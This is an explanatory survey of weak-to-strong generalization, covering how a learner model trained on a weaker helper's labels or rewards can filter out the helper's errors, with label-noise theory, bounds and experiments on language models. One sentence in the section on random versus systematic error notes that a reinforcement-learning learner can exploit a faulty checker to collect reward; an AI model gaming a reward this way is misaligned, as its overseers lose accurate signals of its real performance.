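# How much imperfection in a helper model a stronger learner can tolerate

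## What a helper model passes on, and what it means to tolerate its errors

Developers often use one machine-learning model, the helper, to train another, the learner. The helper may label training data, write examples, score answers or choose exercises far more cheaply than human experts would, but it makes mistakes. Some learners still end up better than their helpers, and a few end up fully correct, but others keep the helper's mistakes permanently.

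In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) trained a small language model on correct answers to classification questions and had it answer new ones. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, GPT-4, on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-4 on the correct answers. The version trained on the small model's answers was typically more accurate than the small model but less accurate than the version trained on the correct answers.

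Labels are one of five channels through which a helper can influence a learner:

- labels: the helper attaches an answer to each input, and training treats that answer (a pseudo-label) as the correct one;
- imitated outputs: the helper writes whole answers, or supplies its probability for each possible next word, and the learner trains to reproduce them (distillation);
- rewards: the helper scores answers that the learner has written;
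- the learner's own earlier outputs: an earlier version of the learner takes the helper's place, and its text or labels go back into the training data;
- choice of tasks: the helper picks the problems, while the answers or scores come from elsewhere.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual way to use labels and imitated outputs. For each input, the training program measures how much probability the learner gives to the target answer, then adjusts the learner's parameters to raise that probability. The procedure doesn't check whether the target is correct, so it trains the learner toward wrong answers just as it does toward right ones.

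A learner that receives rewards has no target to copy, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which the learner writes several answers to one question and a checker marks each 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark and divides by the standard deviation. If one answer in four passes, it gets a value of about +1.7 and the other three get about −0.6 each. Training then makes the first more likely and the rest less likely, even when the checker's marks are wrong. When no program can mark the answers, developers often use a reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of pairs of answers. Its predictions become the score.

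Recycled outputs can enter by either route. Task choice affects where the training effort goes, but doesn't change any target or score. Another important difference is that the mistakes in a fixed set of labels are there before training starts, while in reinforcement learning the learner's own answers determine which of the checker's mistakes come up, and how often.

### Three standards of success

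"The learner tolerates the helper's errors" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that the learner outperforms the helper. A stricter standard is that it reaches the clean ceiling, the performance the same learner would reach with correct supervision. The strictest is that it is fully correct. People confuse these standards, and a result that meets the weakest can sound like one that meets the strictest.

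Burns and colleagues measure the distance between the helper and the ceiling with a ratio, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (learner − helper) / (clean ceiling − helper)

Suppose a helper is right 60% of the time, the clean ceiling is 90%, and the learner reaches 75%. The PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the learner did no better than its helper, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct supervision. The learner in this example clearly beats its helper but still gets a quarter of the questions wrong. Even with a PGR of 1 it would get a tenth wrong, because the ceiling also reflects the learner's own limits.

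The PGR is sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the helper and ceiling are close together. With a helper at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a change of one percentage point in the learner's accuracy moves the PGR by 0.5. Computing the PGR also requires correct labels, so it can be used only in experiments where those labels exist. Someone who relies on a helper because nobody can supply the right answers cannot measure the ceiling directly.

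### Why the error rate does not settle the matter

Suppose a helper sorts inputs into ten classes and 40% of its labels are wrong. Whether a learner can recover from these errors depends on how they are distributed.

In one version, the errors are spread evenly. Each type of input gets the right label 60% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 4.4% of the time. A learner that finds the most frequent label for each type of input will be fully correct, even though 40% of its training labels were wrong.

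In the other version, the helper makes the same number of errors, but they are all in two-fifths of the input types, and it gives each of those types the same wrong label every time. A learner that picks the most frequent label for each type is therefore wrong on 40% of inputs, just like its helper, and more data only reinforces the wrong labels.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turn this contrast into a theorem. They define a "relative signal strength" for each input. Where the true label is certain, it is simply the right label's share of the noisy labels minus the share of its strongest rival, or zero if a wrong label leads. For a learner that ignores the noise and fits the labels as well as it can, their bound on the extra error has two parts:

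extra error ≤ ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n), up to constants and logarithms

Here ε is the share of inputs with signal strength at most κ, n is the number of examples, and V measures how rich the learner's set of possible rules is. The bound assumes that this set contains the best rule for the noisy labels. More data shrinks the second part of the bound but does not change ε.

With evenly spread errors, κ is about 0.56, and the same guarantee takes roughly three times as many examples as with clean labels. If all the errors on each input went to a single wrong label, the split would be 60 to 40 and κ would fall to 0.2. The right answer would still be recoverable, but with about 25 times as many examples. With the errors concentrated on two-fifths of the input types, ε is 0.4 and no amount of data helps. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on error, which is 36% here. No method that uses only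 the noisy labels can guarantee less error across all problems of this sort. Knowing which inputs were affected and guessing at random on them would also give 36%. Evenly spread errors, by contrast, leave the right answer recoverable at any error rate below 90%, the point at which all ten labels become equally likely.

Real mistakes fall between these versions, and are sometimes closer to the benign one than the raw error rate suggests. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of small photographs in ten categories, where 40.21% of the labels from human annotators were wrong. They estimate that the most likely label is wrong for at most 4% of the images, but call this a conjecture because it rests on the predictions of two fitted classifiers. Still, a simple classifier trained on the human labels scored 95.71% on the test images.

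This is the distinction between random and systematic error. An error is random when, given the truth, it does not depend on the input or the learner's answer, following the definition Egashira and colleagues give for rewards. It is systematic when it recurs on a recognisable kind of input or answer, so a learner can learn it. In reinforcement learning, a systematic error may also be exploitable, meaning the learner can trigger it and collect the reward. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers in reinforcement learning and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

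### What theory guarantees for random errors

The oldest guarantees cover random errors only. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered yes-or-no labels that each flip independently with some probability η below one half. Their learner has a finite list of candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. This works, and the reason takes one line. A rule that is wrong on a share d of inputs disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

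d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees least. With 40% of labels flipped, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of them and a rule that is wrong on a tenth of inputs disagrees with 42%. Without noise the two figures would be 0% and 10%. So the noise does not hide the right rule, it narrows the gap by the factor (1 − 2η), and the learner needs more examples to see it. (Actually finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally intractable, which is a separate problem.)

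Angluin and Laird contrast this with malicious errors, where an adversary picks the corrupted examples and a learner can tolerate very few of them. They cite a result by Kearns and Li that, for a wide range of problems, no algorithm can guarantee an error below 5% once the adversary controls 5% of the examples. Independent flips at a rate of 40% would only slow learning down.

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) lets the flip rate depend on the true class, but still not on the input. Suppose a helper misses 40% of positive cases and never raises a false alarm. A learner that fits these labels perfectly calls an input positive only when the true chance of a positive exceeds 83%, so it also misses positives. The paper shows that reweighting the errors corrects this, and in this example counting each missed positive as 0.7 and each false alarm as 0.3 returns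 the cut-off to 50%. With such corrections, the learner approaches the best result achievable with clean labels as data grows, provided the two flip rates sum to less than 1. On a synthetic dataset, the paper's methods exceeded 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. One minus the sum of the flip rates is also the Youden index, which measures how informative a checker's marks are in reinforcement learning.

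All of this rests on independence, and a helper model does not flip coins. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to the classical noise models on exactly this ground. A helper's label is a function of the input, so certain inputs get the wrong label and will get it again however often one asks. (Sampling a model's answers at random loosens this somewhat, but its favourite mistakes stay its favourites.)

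A helper's mistakes are systematic in the harmful sense only if the learner can find the pattern in them. Burns and colleagues showed this with experiments on science questions. They built helpers that were given only some of the features available to the learner, so the learner could in principle reproduce every mistake. It largely did, and was barely more accurate than the helpers. When they replaced the helpers' labels with true labels flipped at random to the same accuracy, the learner became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also added random flips to one helper's labels, and the learner recovered roughly the accuracy the helper had before the flips, because it filtered out the random errors but still learned the systematic ones.

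In an extreme test of imitation, Burns and colleagues included the helper's answer in every prompt, which made it trivial to copy. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002.

### Random errors can stick too

Random errors don't always cancel out, because a network with enough capacity and training time can learn each wrong label individually. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, and ordinary networks still fit the training set perfectly. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks fit both the right and the wrong ones, and error on new images rose steadily as the share of random labels increased.

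Seemingly in contrast, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that a network still reached 91% accuracy on handwritten digits after they added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Since a random label is right one time in ten, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, against 10 in 101 for each wrong digit, and this small lead was enough for the network to learn from. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy held up even when the wrong labels favoured particular digits, until a wrong label became about as common as the correct one.

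Rolnick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the studies treated correct labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced them with noisy ones, so more noise left fewer correct examples. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the correct labels and added noisy ones. Even so, the network needed more clean labels as the noise increased: about 2,000 to reach 90% accuracy with ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty.

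A model can also memorise the wrong answer to a question and still be able to work out the right one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on four-digit addition with 5% of the sums wrong, and scored the first digit of each answer. After 4,000 steps, the model gave the correct first digit on nearly all the mislabelled training sums, although it had never been shown their correct answers. From about step 5,000 it began to memorise the wrong answers, but it stayed almost perfect on new sums. Du and colleagues expect this not to hold when a larger share of the training answers is wrong.

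Stopping training early does not always work, though it would have worked well there. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks on clock-style arithmetic, where sums wrap around at 113, and updated on the whole training set at every step. The networks fit the wrong labels sooner than the right ones. With 80% of the labels wrong, the networks did poorly on new problems. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect, which shows that the networks had learned the correct rule. They knew which part to keep because mathematicians already understand how a network can solve this task. Another of their methods, which did not use that knowledge, recovered less.

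To limit the effect of wrong labels, Zhu and colleagues trained only a simple classifier on them, on top of image features. Its accuracy held nearly steady as random label noise increased, while a network trained end to end on the same labels became less accurate.

In each of these cases, the correction came from something the wrong labels had not affected, such as other labels on similar inputs, features learned beforehand, or the algebra of the task. When a helper errs on a whole kind of input, there are no good labels of that kind to outnumber the bad ones, so the correction has to come from outside the labels. For labels, imitated outputs, rewards, recycled outputs and task choice alike, the question is therefore what information independent of the helper's mistake could correct it.

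## Why a learner can filter out some of the errors in its labels

A learner trained only on a helper's labels can avoid learning some of the errors in them, even though it isn't told which labels are wrong. This happens when the learner either cannot represent an error or cannot reproduce it without contradicting correct labels on similar inputs.

### Errors the learner cannot express

The mathematics is simplest when the labels are numbers, such as the solubility of a molecule, and training minimises the average squared difference between predictions and labels. Suppose also that training adjusts only the weights that combine a fixed set of features, as when developers freeze a pretrained network and fit a new last layer. The functions such a learner can express form a subspace, which means that adding two of them, or scaling one, gives another function it can express.

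Call the true function f and the helper's labels g = f + e, so that e is the helper's error on each input. This error splits into two parts. Pe is the projection of e, the function in the subspace that lies closest to it, and Qe is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with everything the learner can express. The two parts are at right angles, so their mean squares add as in Pythagoras's theorem:

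‖e‖² = ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖²

Here ‖e‖² is the mean of e² over all inputs, which is the helper's squared error.

Training projects the labels in the same way. With enough data, the learner converges to Pg = Pf + Pe. If it can express the truth, Pf = f, so the learner's error is Pe, and training removes Qe.

Suppose the helper's error has two uncorrelated components of size 1 and 2, so its squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A learner that can express the truth and the first component, but not the second, ends with a squared error of 1. If it can express the truth and the second component, but not the first, it ends with 4. If it can express all three, it copies the helper exactly and its squared error stays at 5, however much data it trains on.

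The last case resembles the experiment in which Burns and colleagues gave their helpers only some of the learner's features. Independent random errors are at the other extreme, because hardly any of their variation lies in a small subspace. A learner with k adjustable weights and n labels keeps only about k/n of the noise's mean square, so with 100 weights and 10,000 labels, about 1% remains.

### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

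If the learner can express the truth, Qe is also the difference between the helper's labels and the learner's predictions. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) calls the mean square of this difference the misfit. The helper's error is ‖Pe‖² + ‖Qe‖² and the learner's is ‖Pe‖², so the gain equals the misfit. This is useful because computing the misfit requires no correct labels.

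Their theorem also covers learners whose expressible functions form any convex set, meaning that a blend of two expressible functions is expressible too. For these the gain is at least the misfit:

learner's error ≤ helper's error − misfit

The proof relies on training picking the point in the set nearest to the helper. One line runs from that point to the helper and another runs from it to the truth. If the angle between them were less than 90°, a small step toward the truth would also bring the learner closer to the helper, so the point would not be the nearest one. The angle is therefore at least 90°, which means the squared distance from the helper to the truth is at least the sum of the squared lengths of the two lines.

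All of this changes when the learner cannot express the truth. Even correct labels then leave it with an error A = ‖Qf‖², which is its clean ceiling written as an error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give the exact result for a subspace:

learner's error = A + ‖Pe‖²

gain = ‖Qe‖² − A

So the learner removes the filtered part of the helper's error but adds A. If A is 2 in the earlier example, the learner's error is 3 or 6 instead of 1 or 4, and 6 is worse than the helper's 5. The misfit is now misleading, because the learner sometimes disagrees with the helper where the helper was right.

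For convex sets, Charikar and colleagues handle this case by adding terms to their bound. One is of order √ε, where ε is the smallest squared error the learner could reach with correct labels. The others account for limited data and shrink as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. The √ε term can be large even for a good learner. If ε is 0.01, the term is of order 0.1, which could exceed the whole gain.

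They tested the relation on molecules. The learner was a pretrained transformer with a new linear layer, and the helpers were much smaller transformers of eight sizes. On a dataset of lipophilicity (how readily a compound dissolves in fat), they subtracted the misfit from each helper's error to predict the error of the learner trained on its labels. The learner with the lowest predicted error, 0.90, also had the lowest true error, 1.07. But all eight true errors were higher than predicted, by 0.04 to 0.17, and the predicted ranking was only roughly right. The method also requires correct labels to measure the helper's error.

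Another of their experiments shows that the same misfit can mean a gain or a loss in accuracy, depending on which model's features suit the truth better. They usually pretrained a two-layer helper and an eight-layer learner on ten synthetic tasks with 2,000 examples each. When they cut this to five tasks with 250 examples each, the helper acquired the better features. Training the learner on the helper's labels then lowered the learner's accuracy by roughly the amount of the misfit.

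*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the relation between misfit and gain to a wider family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The relation assumes that the functions a learner can represent form a convex set, which is seldom true of real networks. The paper therefore also analyses combinations of k learners, for which the relation holds up to an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

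### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

A different argument, which doesn't need a subspace, applies to classification. Suppose a helper labels a film review negative because it contains the word "horrible", although the reviewer wrote that the villain was horrible and the film wonderful. Many paraphrases of this review avoid the word or include another that the helper classifies correctly. If a learner gives paraphrases the same label, then repeating the helper's mistake means mislabeling these paraphrases too. This raises the learner's training error wherever the helper labeled them correctly.

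Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound. They assign each input a neighbourhood, such as its fluent paraphrases, and require that groups of correctly labelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours. They call this property expansion. For two sets of inputs A and B, (c, q)-expansion means that every subset U of B that makes up more than a share q of B satisfies

share of A that neighbours U > c × share of B that lies in U

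To study correction, let A be the wrongly labelled inputs of one class and B the correctly labelled inputs of that class. If c = 0.8, any group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs must have more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones as neighbours. The value of c is large when the mistakes are mixed in with correct labels, and close to zero when they sit in a region of their own. The condition only has to hold for the groups that the learner's possible mistakes can produce, which is a much weaker requirement than holding for every subset.

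Let α be the helper's error rate on the class, assumed to be below one half, and let r be the share of inputs where the learner gives some neighbour a different label. If q is small enough, and the learner fits the labels well and is stable on most inputs, then

learner's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 3c/2) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Without expansion, theory only guarantees that the learner's error is at most its disagreement with the helper plus α. Expansion shrinks the second term and makes it negative once c exceeds 2/3. A learner that copied every wrong label would have to separate near-identical inputs, which makes r large. Because few real models are stable on every paraphrase, Lang and colleagues also prove a version for learners that give most inputs the same label as most of those inputs' neighbours.

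One test of this used film reviews from IMDb. The helper labelled each review by whether "incredible" or "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label when the counts were equal. The learner was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into lists of numbers. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 supplied the neighbours.

| True class | Measured c | Helper's error | Bound on learner's error | Learner's error, worst of five runs |
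|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

As the bounds had suggested, the learner corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did fairly well on reviews the rule had left unlabelled, with errors of 0.16 on negative reviews and 0.29 on positive ones. The measured values of c are probably too high, though, because finding the group with the least expansion is computationally intractable, and Lang and colleagues instead took the lowest value from a randomised search. They also describe their experiments as limited in scope.

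The learner's features also affect whether it can filter out label errors. A classifier that only counts words could match the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", without learning anything else.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) examines which training examples make the correction possible. In its setup, an input may contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the learner can use, or both. When an input contains both, the helper can label it fairly accurately using the easy pattern. The learner picks up the hard pattern from these inputs and can then classify inputs that contain only the hard pattern, which the helper labels poorly.

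The number of inputs with both patterns therefore limits learning, however large the whole dataset is. In the synthetic experiments, a learner with very few such inputs struggled even with the easy pattern, while one with many approached the accuracy it would have had with true labels. Someone collecting unlabelled data might do better to look for these inputs than to collect more data of every kind.

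### Where the filter comes from

In the projection argument, the learner improves on the helper when the learner's features capture the truth but not the helper's mistakes. This can happen because the learner is larger or has seen more pretraining data. The way a learner is trained may also keep it from learning all the mistakes, even if it could express every one.

One way a learner can filter out label errors is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In ridge regression, the most common form, the learner keeps a fraction ψ/(ψ + λ) of the labels' component in each direction, where ψ measures how strongly the learner's features vary in that direction and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the learner keeps 91% of the component in a strong direction with ψ = 1, and 9% in a weak one with ψ = 0.01. This helps if the truth lies mostly in strong directions and the helper's errors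 in weak ones, but otherwise the penalty removes the truth instead.

Regularisation can also make wrong labels better than right ones. Li and Cai give the example of a learner that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the helper answers 2, the learner correctly answers 1, whereas with correct labels it would answer 0.5. The squared error is 1 for the helper and 0.25 for a learner trained on correct labels (the clean ceiling), so the learner's PGR, measured by reductions in squared error, is 1.33. PGR can exceed 1 because a helper's errors can happen to offset the training procedure's bias.

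Early stopping has a similar effect. After training for a time t, a linear learner that starts from zero has fit a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of the labels' component in each direction. At t = 5, it has fit 99% of the component in a direction with ψ = 1, but only 5% in a direction with ψ = 0.01. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that early stopping is enough for a learner to beat its helper in two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The wide learner learns the truth before it learns the errors of its narrow helper. If training continues indefinitely, it ends up copying the helper.

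Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether the learner needs any such advantage. Their helper and learner were both linear models with p weights, trained by the same rule without a penalty or early stopping. They fitted the helper to noisy true labels and the learner to the helper's answers on m fresh inputs. When many sets of weights fitted equally well, the rule was to use the smallest weights.

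When m is at least p, the labels determine every weight, so the learner copies the helper exactly. When m is less than p, the learner keeps only the part of the helper's weights that the labels on its m inputs determine, and sets the rest to zero. On average, it keeps more in directions where the inputs vary more. If the helper's weights contain relatively more truth and less error in those directions, the learner beats the helper, even though it matches every label.

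So something must still limit what the learner absorbs, and here the amount of data does, but the learner doesn't need to be more capable. This limit doesn't help if inputs vary equally in all directions, because the learner then retains the same share of truth and error. Zeinalpour and Najafi therefore study inputs whose variance in the i-th direction falls as i^(−a). For a between 1 and 2, any m below p that grows in proportion to p gives an improvement. For a between 2 and about 2.4, m must also exceed a certain fraction of p, because with too few labels the learner loses too much of the truth.

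They then gave the learner more random features than the helper. How much error the learner filtered out depended on whether labels or features were scarcer. Adding labels helped when features were scarcer, but could eventually eliminate the improvement when labels were scarcer. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that Busbridge and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models in 2025, where too many helper-labelled examples eventually removed the learner's advantage.

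### How large the improvement can be

Medvedev and colleagues also found a limit on how much a learner can improve on its helper. They scale the target so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. If the helper's error is L, the learner's error is at least ¾L², however wide the learner is and whenever training stops. The learner can therefore be much more accurate than its helper if the helper is already accurate, but not if the helper is near chance. Using a chain of learners, each trained on the one before, doesn't overcome this limit.

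Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that the learner's error can scale as the square of the helper's. They studied targets on a high-dimensional sphere. Such targets can be split into components of different degrees, much as a sound can be split into frequencies. When the target is a single degree-two component and the helper has d³ neurons, where d is the number of input dimensions, the helper's error is of order 1/d and the learner's is of order 1/d². For d = 100, that is roughly 1% for the helper and 0.01% for the learner, up to constant factors.

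The improvement depends on when training stops. The learner picks up simple components first, while the helper's errors lie mostly in components so complex that the helper's limited width can barely represent them. The learner therefore learns the target before it learns those errors, and training can stop in between.

The assumptions are demanding. The helper has unlimited true labels, so its only weakness is its limited width, and the learner is infinitely wide. Training must stop at a time that depends on the target's degree. The result also assumes that the network's actual errors follow formulas derived for Gaussian features. The simulations match these formulas closely.

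Oliveira and Paquette also consider a degree-two target with a small degree-four component added. In one example, the helper has d³ neurons, too few to learn the new component. Because the component is small, the helper's error is still only of order 1/d. But the learner can reduce that error by no more than a constant factor, since the labels contain no information about the component the helper failed to learn.

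In the other example, the helper has d⁵ neurons and can learn both components. The learner improves on the helper, but its error scales only as the helper's error to the power 5/3. By the time the learner has learned the small component, it has also begun to copy the helper's errors on the large one. Still, as long as the helper can represent the whole target, a range of stopping times gives an improvement that grows with d.

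These limits concern squared error, which depends on the size of each prediction, whereas a classifier only has to rank the right class first. Wu and Sahai, in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), study a classification model in which the helper's labels are barely better than random guessing. Depending on the setting, the learner either does about as poorly as random guessing or classifies almost perfectly. The result resembles Angluin and Laird's for randomly flipped labels, but Wu and Sahai's learner needs better features than the helper's.

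### Why the most accurate helper may not be the best one

A developer choosing among several helpers may do better with one that isn't the most accurate, because the learner filters out part of each helper's error. Suppose the learner can express the truth, and one helper's error has a component of size 1 that the learner will inherit and a component of size 3 that it will filter out. The helper's squared error is 10, but the learner's will be 1. A second helper's error has a single component of size 2, which the learner will inherit, so the helper and the learner will both have a squared error of 4.

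Li and Cai prove that the same problem arises when helpers are combined. The standard way to weight several forecasts gives little weight to a helper with large errors, even if the learner would have filtered out nearly all of them. The resulting learner's avoidable error can be larger than the lowest possible by any factor. Li and Cai's experiments use only synthetic data, so how often this matters in practice is an open question. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a helper's accuracy and its value to the learner was 0.34 when the helpers' errors had structure and 0.70 when they were spread evenly over all directions.

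Unlabelled data cannot always reveal which helper is better, even in unlimited amounts. Li and Cai show this with three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The learner can express combinations of u and z but not v. Helper 1 answers 2u + z + v and helper 2 answers −2u + z − v. The truth is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. These are the squared errors:

| True function | Helper 1 | Learner trained on helper 1 | Helper 2 | Learner trained on helper 2 |
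|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 |

Without true labels, the two worlds look identical because the inputs, the helpers' answers and the trained learners are the same in both. The misfit is 1 in every case, yet training on helper 1's labels raises the error by 1 in the first world and lowers it by 3 in the second. The best blend gives helper 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second, with an error of 2 in both. Someone who can't tell the worlds apart can do no better in the worst case than an equal blend, which has an error of 2.25.

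Clean labels resolve this, and choosing among helpers may take fewer of them than training the learner directly, because k helpers leave at most k − 1 unknown quantities to estimate, however many features the learner has. With n clean labels, Li and Cai's method produces a blend whose squared error is, on average, within about v²(k − 1)/n of the best blend's, where v² is an upper limit on the mean square of the clean labels. With five helpers and 400 clean labels, that difference is at most about 1% of v². Randomly chosen clean labels may still miss rare kinds of input, and more unlabelled data cannot make up for that.

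### What linear models leave out

Most of these results describe learners that have fixed features and start with all weights at zero. Fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained weights and changes the model's features. Li and Cai's identities do not apply to nonlinear fine-tuning. The limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved does not cover a pretrained starting point, so we can't use it to determine how far a language model may surpass its helper.

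Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, defend linear models as an approximation. Very wide networks behave during training much like linear models with fixed features, and earlier work found that the fine-tuning of language models roughly fits a similar description. In their linear analysis, the learner takes one small step per example and filters out noise left over from the helper's training. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* reports that a regularised learner's advantage can even change the scaling law of its test error, which is how fast the error falls as resources grow.

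Some of the theory lets features change. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) studies a small nonlinear network trained on a linear helper's labels. When data are plentiful and training stops early enough, the network predicts the true label for every training example, including those the helper mislabelled. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a two-layer learner in which pretraining has already encoded which features matter for each task, so the helper's labels only have to draw out that information. This may be closer to what happens in a language model, but the analysis assumes the information is present and does not explain how pretraining produces it.

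The projection argument is also harder to apply to large networks. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained could fit completely random labels, so they could fit almost any error. If such a network filters out a helper's mistakes, the reason must be what it learns first and what it learned in earlier training, and a subspace fixed in advance doesn't describe either of these.

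## How much of the gap weak labels have closed in experiments

Language models trained on a weaker helper's labels usually outperform the helper, but they have closed anywhere from about a tenth to nearly all of the gap. Much of this variation comes from the training method. The most successful methods also use more correct information than one would expect from the term "weak labels".

### The first measurements

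Burns and colleagues paired helpers and learners of many sizes from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, chess puzzles where the model had to find the best move, and the preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

On the language tasks, plain fine-tuning gave a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak helpers, and often above 0.5 for the largest learners. On chess, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest helpers and could exceed 0.4 when the two models were similar in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants, where the PGR was about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2.

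Burns and colleagues then changed the training target so that the learner could disagree with its helper. Their "auxiliary confidence loss" amounts to training on a blend:

target = (1 − α) × helper's probability + α × learner's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the helper gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the learner's answer rounds to "yes", and α, the weight on the learner's rounded answer, is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training moves the learner toward "yes" against the helper's label. The weight starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the learner can first pick up the task from the labels.

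With the smallest helper and the largest learner, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It made results slightly worse for smaller learners. The blend also trains the learner partly on its own outputs, which carries separate risks when done for longer.

On chess, Burns and colleagues trained a chain of three increasingly large models. The helper's labels trained the first, which labelled 50,000 new puzzles to train the second, and the second did the same for the largest. This improved the performance gap recovered (PGR), especially for the largest learners. The same method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because chess was the only task where PGR fell as the gap between the models widened, and so the only one where several small steps seemed likely to work better than one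 large step.

### Did learners copy the mistakes?

Learners copied some of their helper's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, their rate of agreement with the helper was often higher than the helper's accuracy, which is only possible if they shared some of its errors. But larger learners copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

The copying also took time. When the gap between the models was large, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the labels. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language tasks and 0.05 on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because finding the peak requires correct labels.

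The kind of error also affected how quickly learners copied it. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest questions, learners copied the error quickly. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Real helper errors fell in between, as learners improved at first and then began copying them.

These results may overstate how well human supervision would work. Pretraining rarely prepares a language model to predict a smaller model's mistakes, but it includes an enormous amount of human writing, so the model could learn human mistakes much more easily.

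### Agents that searched for better methods

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on AI agents that looked for better ways to train on weak labels. The helper was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the learner was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. The main task was to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

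The report sets out five of the agents' methods, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, though not the one that scored 0.97. The 0.93 method works as follows:

1. The learner reads each pair of answers in both orders. A probe (a small classifier that reads the learner's internal activations) looks for a direction that separates better answers from worse ones. It uses no labels, only the requirement that the verdict reverse when the answers swap places.
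2. The probe cannot tell which end of this direction means "better", so the program chooses the end that agrees with most of the helper's labels.
3. The program resamples the training pairs, heavily discounting those where the probe and the helper disagree. The learner trains on this sample for one pass, using the helper's labels.
4. The program tries small random changes to some of the learner's weights and keeps moving in directions that make its verdicts more confident and more consistent when the answers swap places. This stage uses no labels at all.
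5. It repeats everything with 16 random seeds and averages the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

So the helper mostly guides the search in the right direction, and much of the remaining information comes from the learner's own activations. Passing the consistency test does not guarantee correctness, because a learner that always preferred the longer answer would pass it perfectly.

Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be right. Suppose the untrained learner gives answer A an 80% chance of being better and the helper picks B. If the helper is right 70% of the time on such pairs, Bayes' rule puts the chance that A is better at 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 63%. The learner still trains toward A, but less firmly than before. The method estimates the helper's reliability from features such as its confidence and its agreement with the learner, then repeats the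 calculation twice with the newly trained learner's predictions.

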